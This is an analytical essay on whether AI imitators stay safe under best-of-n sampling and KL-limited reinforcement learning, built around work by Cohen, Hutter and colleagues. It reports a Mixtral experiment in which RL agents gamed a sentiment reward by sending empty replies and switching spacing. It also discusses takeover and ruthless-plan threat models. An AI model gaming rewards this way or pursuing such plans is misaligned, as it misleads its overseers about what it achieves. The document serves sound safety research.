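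Take any program that predicts the demonstrators, and add an instruction to it. If a certain event $E$ ever happens, the demonstrator will from then on act so as to earn nearly the highest possible reward. The new program is longer by

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(c) + d$$

bits, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something. $U$ is the reward function, $c$ is a number that the search for a high-reward policy needs, and $d$ is a small constant. The new program therefore starts with $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the old one. Until $E$ happens, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio between them.

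This holds for every program, so when $E$ first happens, the imitator assigns at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of its probability to the reward-seeking policy. Even though the demonstrators would never have behaved this way, an agent can switch to that policy with a total divergence of at most $\Delta$ bits, no matter how long it keeps acting.

More training data barely helps. The theorem requires $E$ to be an event that has not happened before, and the simplest such event becomes more complex as data accumulate. But Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

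They don't conclude that KL divergence is the wrong penalty. Another common measure, total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to any event. If developers limit this distance instead, only the actions that maximize the reward become more likely, even when the base model imitates people perfectly.

How much the theorem matters for best-of-n depends on the size of $\Delta$. If it were 20 bits, the imitator would follow the reward-seeking policy in about one run in a million, and a selector that scores reward would find it among a few million samples. If it were 200 bits, no feasible number of samples would be enough, although reinforcement learning with a loose enough penalty might still find the policy. Nobody has worked out $\Delta$ for a realistic case. Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute, and language models may treat simple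 hypotheses differently. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about systems that come closer to that kind of reasoning.

### An agent that learned to say nothing

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. In a conversation between a student and a teacher, Mixtral wrote the student's lines and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. The agent's reward was a small sentiment model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive each student reply sounded. The agent's design limited its total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens. By the usual formula, best-of-n reaches these divergences at about 60,000 and 1.3 billion samples.

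The agents with a divergence budget of 20 nats learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, which the sentiment model rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 each. Most of the divergence came from the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral assigned high probability to more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. The agents also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation and earned more rewards. The agents with a budget of 10 nats moved towards the same strategy but succeeded only partly.

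In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained Mixtral teacher to the 20-nat agents 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agents 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total limit, empty turns were at least as frequent, even though the average divergence per token was lower. A seemingly strict limit per token can therefore still allow an agent to change the whole conversation.

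A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agents were further from real conversations than from Mixtral. This is plausible, but nobody has counted such conversations, and damaged web pages may well contain transcripts with empty turns. The evidence also comes from only six agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test the theory's claim that high-reward strategies are simple because they are optimal, since silence is simple whether or not it is optimal.

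Cohen and Hutter, two of the paper's four authors, also argue that imitation is probably safe. Their reply to David Krueger shows that the two positions are compatible. Krueger suggested that "achieve the goal optimally" may be a simpler description of some human actions than "achieve the goal as a human would", so an imitator might learn the optimal version. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to account for all its data. A hypothesis that people act optimally in a few special contexts and like people everywhere else is needlessly complicated.

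The programs in the theorem are complicated in this way, and the factor of $2^{-\Delta}$ is the penalty for that complexity. The penalty can make the behavior too rare to matter in ordinary samples, even though a procedure that searches for it could still find it. Whether best-of-n is likely to find it depends on the number of samples.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues recommend replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen and colleagues had introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It also weighs hypotheses about the demonstrator, but it doesn't average their predictions. It keeps only the leading hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

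$$I_\alpha(a \mid h) = \min_{\nu \in M_\alpha} \nu(a \mid h)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $h$ is everything that has happened so far, and $M_\alpha$ is the set of leading hypotheses. A hypothesis is in the set if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it. When the leading hypotheses disagree, the lowest probabilities they assign to each action add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

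The toy example is a travel agent who picks restaurant features for three demanding clients. The imitator considers about half a million hypotheses about the agent's choices. At one point, the leading hypotheses gave one combination of features probabilities from 11% to 44%, so the imitator used the lowest, 11%. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or in roughly 4% of the cases where a client wanted a recommendation. Clients would quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes, but none quit.

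As long as the true demonstrator is among the leading hypotheses, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. The same holds for a whole output, because its probability is a product of such terms. If the imitator writes $n$ outputs without help and a selector picks one, then

$$P(\text{returned output shows X}) \le n\,D(X)$$

where $D(X)$ is the demonstrator's own probability of doing X. For an ordinary imitator, the limit depends on the imitator's probability of X, which may be much higher. With the pessimistic imitator, an act that the demonstrator would never take stays impossible however many samples the system draws. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues prove that any agent within a given KL divergence of this imitator is within the same divergence of the demonstrator.

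The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that one of the hypotheses describes the demonstrator exactly. That hypothesis always stays among the leading ones with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its starting weight, so the developer also has to estimate $w$ to choose $\alpha$.

The limit on requests for help is also weak. The theorem bounds only the expected sum, over all time, of the cubed probability of asking at each step. An imitator that asked with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ would satisfy the theorem and still ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps. For the travel agent, if all hypotheses start with equal weight, the bound is about $10^{50}$. The imitator actually asked fewer than 500 times per run on average, so the method can work far better than the theorem guarantees.

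Another theorem covers the whole course of events, including steps where the demonstrator helps. It implies that if an event becomes unlikely enough under the demonstrator, it becomes unlikely under the imitator too. But with the travel agent's numbers, the theorem gives no useful limit unless the event's probability under the demonstrator has more than $10^{16}$ zeros after the decimal point.

Nobody has a practical version for language models, though Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards one. They are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible, because the group might omit an important hypothesis. They also concede that keeping a system from radically inhuman behavior could limit how far its intelligence can exceed ours.

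### How much the n-times limit protects

Defenders of the ceiling argument have a strong reply that doesn't require a pessimistic imitator. Best-of-n can raise a behavior's probability by at most a factor of $n$. If the imitator does X once in $10^{12}$ samples and the system draws 10,000, the chance that it returns X is at most $10^{-8}$, so any single user is unlikely ever to see it.

A billion uses with 10,000 drafts each produce $10^{13}$ drafts, of which ten on average show X. The system would therefore return X at most ten times on average, compared with 0.001 times if it drew one sample per use. The average comes close to ten only if the selector nearly always prefers X. If the selector chose at random, the average would stay at 0.001.

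Ten cases in a billion uses may be acceptable for a rude email, but not for an act that could kill many people. Lowering the limit to 0.001 cases in a billion uses, with 10,000 samples per use, would require a per-sample probability of $10^{-16}$.

Other procedures have much weaker limits, or none that matter. The table shows how the limits for step-by-step selection and repeated training apply to a behavior whose initial probability is $10^{-12}$.

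| Procedure | Largest possible increase | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary sample | 1 | $10^{-12}$ |
| Best-of-10,000 | $10^4$ | $10^{-8}$ |
| Choosing between two candidates at each of 40 steps | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | 100% |
| Four rounds of training on best-of-64, then one sample | $1.7 \times 10^7$ | 0.002% |
| The same training, then best-of-10,000 | $1.7 \times 10^{11}$ | 17% |
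| A plan spread over three queries, each with best-of-10,000 | $10^{12}$ | 100% |

These are upper limits. Actual increases may be far smaller, especially if the behavior depends on one very unlikely step or never appears in the samples used for training. But the limit of $n$ doesn't rule out a large increase in any of these cases.

The last row is easy to overlook because each query respects the limit. Harms that add up, such as separate mistakes on separate days, still increase by at most a factor of $n$ on average. The increase can be much larger when the harm depends on a combination of outputs. For example, a trading system might make a purchase that is harmless once but causes a crash if repeated daily for a month. Suppose a harm requires ten sessions to each produce an output that has a 1% chance. Without selection, all ten do so once in $10^{20}$ attempts. If each session uses best-of-100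 and the selector prefers that output, all ten do so about 1% of the time. The sessions don't need to communicate, because the same selector favors that output in each of them.

The limit also requires an estimate of $p$. A developer would need about three trillion samples without a single instance of X to be 95% confident that $p$ is below $10^{-12}$. Using the ceiling argument to conclude that $p$ must be tiny because no human would do X assumes that the model imitates humans that accurately, which is what the developer needed to establish.

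### The best human-like output or the highest-scoring one

People commonly describe selection in one of two ways. The optimistic view is that every sample is something a person might have written, so best-of-n returns what a person might write on a very good day. The pessimistic view is that the system searches for whatever the selector scores highly, and ordinary samples are a poor guide to what it will find.

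*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a language model given a prompt saying that a good person is about to describe how to accomplish some task. A single sample is about as safe and as limited as a random good person, so it is very unlikely to take over the world or solve quantum chemistry. With many samples, the system might return the work of a brilliant biologist having the best insight of their life, or the work of a deceptive AI pretending to be that biologist. The post therefore concludes that quantilizers add little to generative models for alignment purposes.

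The post is right that selection can multiply the probabilities of excellent human-like work and of an even higher-scoring inhuman output by the same factor, but the starting probabilities may be very different. For example, the first might be one in 1,000 samples and the second one in a billion.

| Samples | Excellent human-like output | Inhuman output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0000001% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.0001% |
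| 10,000 | 99.99% | 0.001% |
| 10 billion | 0.005% | 99.995% |

The optimistic description fits the first three rows, and the pessimistic one fits the last. After 10,000 samples, further sampling adds almost no human-like successes, but doubling the number of samples still doubles the chance of an inhuman output. A developer who knew these probabilities would stop at a few thousand samples. If the two kinds of output scored equally, about one in a million returned outputs would be inhuman once the system drew many thousands of samples, and drawing more would not change this rate.

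Real developers don't know these probabilities, and the inhuman output may be much less rare than one in a billion. The example also assumes selection from a fixed model. A commenter on the post suggests training the model on its own outputs, so that what it produces as ordinary good research gradually improves. The post's author replies that a continuous path could also lead from an average human to a very dangerous model. The experiments on repeated training can't settle this, since they used small models and mostly measured accuracy.

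The dispute also depends on whether reward or human-likeness is the better guide in new situations. On the LessWrong page for the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, one commenter argues that a system that can work out what would earn reward in a new situation can probably also work out what normal behavior would be. Another replies that reward extends further than behavior. People might reward an AI for winning at chess or curing malaria even if it took steps they would never have taken themselves. Scoring only the result is an advantage when those steps are merely unfamiliar, but it will also let through steps that people would have refused to take.

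### Ability and conduct

The ceiling argument fails as a claim about ability wherever a selector can identify successful outputs. For example, a model that perfectly imitates mathematicians can become more reliable than any of them if a proof checker selects among its samples. Sampling at low temperature can sometimes make an imitator outperform its demonstrators even without a selector.

The claim holds up better for tasks that nobody can check in advance. Cohen and Hutter discuss a scenario from Gwern Branwen in which an imitator comes to treat its own actions as the story of an AI that takes over the world. They answer that a human author could describe a takeover that works in the story but couldn't write a plan that works in reality. Sampling ten thousand versions of the story would add little, because no available selector could identify a plan that would work. Their answer is weaker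 for an agent that can try one step at a time and see the result, because this gives it a partial selector.

The claim about conduct depends on why the demonstrators never did X. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a commenter objects that no human has gained total control over humanity because none was able to, so history doesn't show what people would do if they suddenly could. Another commenter replies that people usually gain power gradually and lose interest in gaining more. Someone with \$10 million would have little reason to take risks to reach \$10 trillion, and a good imitator would share this attitude. The first commenter would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten wanted \$10 trillion without other people's consent, assuming they could get it and spend it. The commenter still thinks imitators are probably safe, but because they will lack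 such power rather than because their motives are good.

If an imitator is safe because it is unable to do something dangerous, every increase in the number of samples, $n$, may weaken that protection, since developers add samples to make the system more capable. If it is safe because its demonstrators would be unwilling, selection weakens the protection only when the selector favors bad conduct. Cohen and Hutter claim that very few humans would accept extinction. That may be enough protection for one sample, but if a selector favors the act, unwillingness must be nearly universal, with the share of samples that show the act far below $1/n$.

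A selector can favor bad conduct without scoring conduct. Suppose an imitator copies its demonstrators perfectly, and 99% of their plans for a difficult task are honest and 1% are ruthless. An honest plan works once in a million attempts, and a ruthless one works once in 10,000. If the selector tests only whether a plan works, ruthless plans rise from 1% of those sampled to about 50% of those accepted, even though nobody asked for ruthlessness.

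A second check, for conduct, could reverse this. If it rejects 99% of the ruthless plans and accepts all the honest ones, the ruthless share falls back to about 1%. The system then needs about twice as many samples to find an acceptable plan, because the second check rejects about half of the plans that work.
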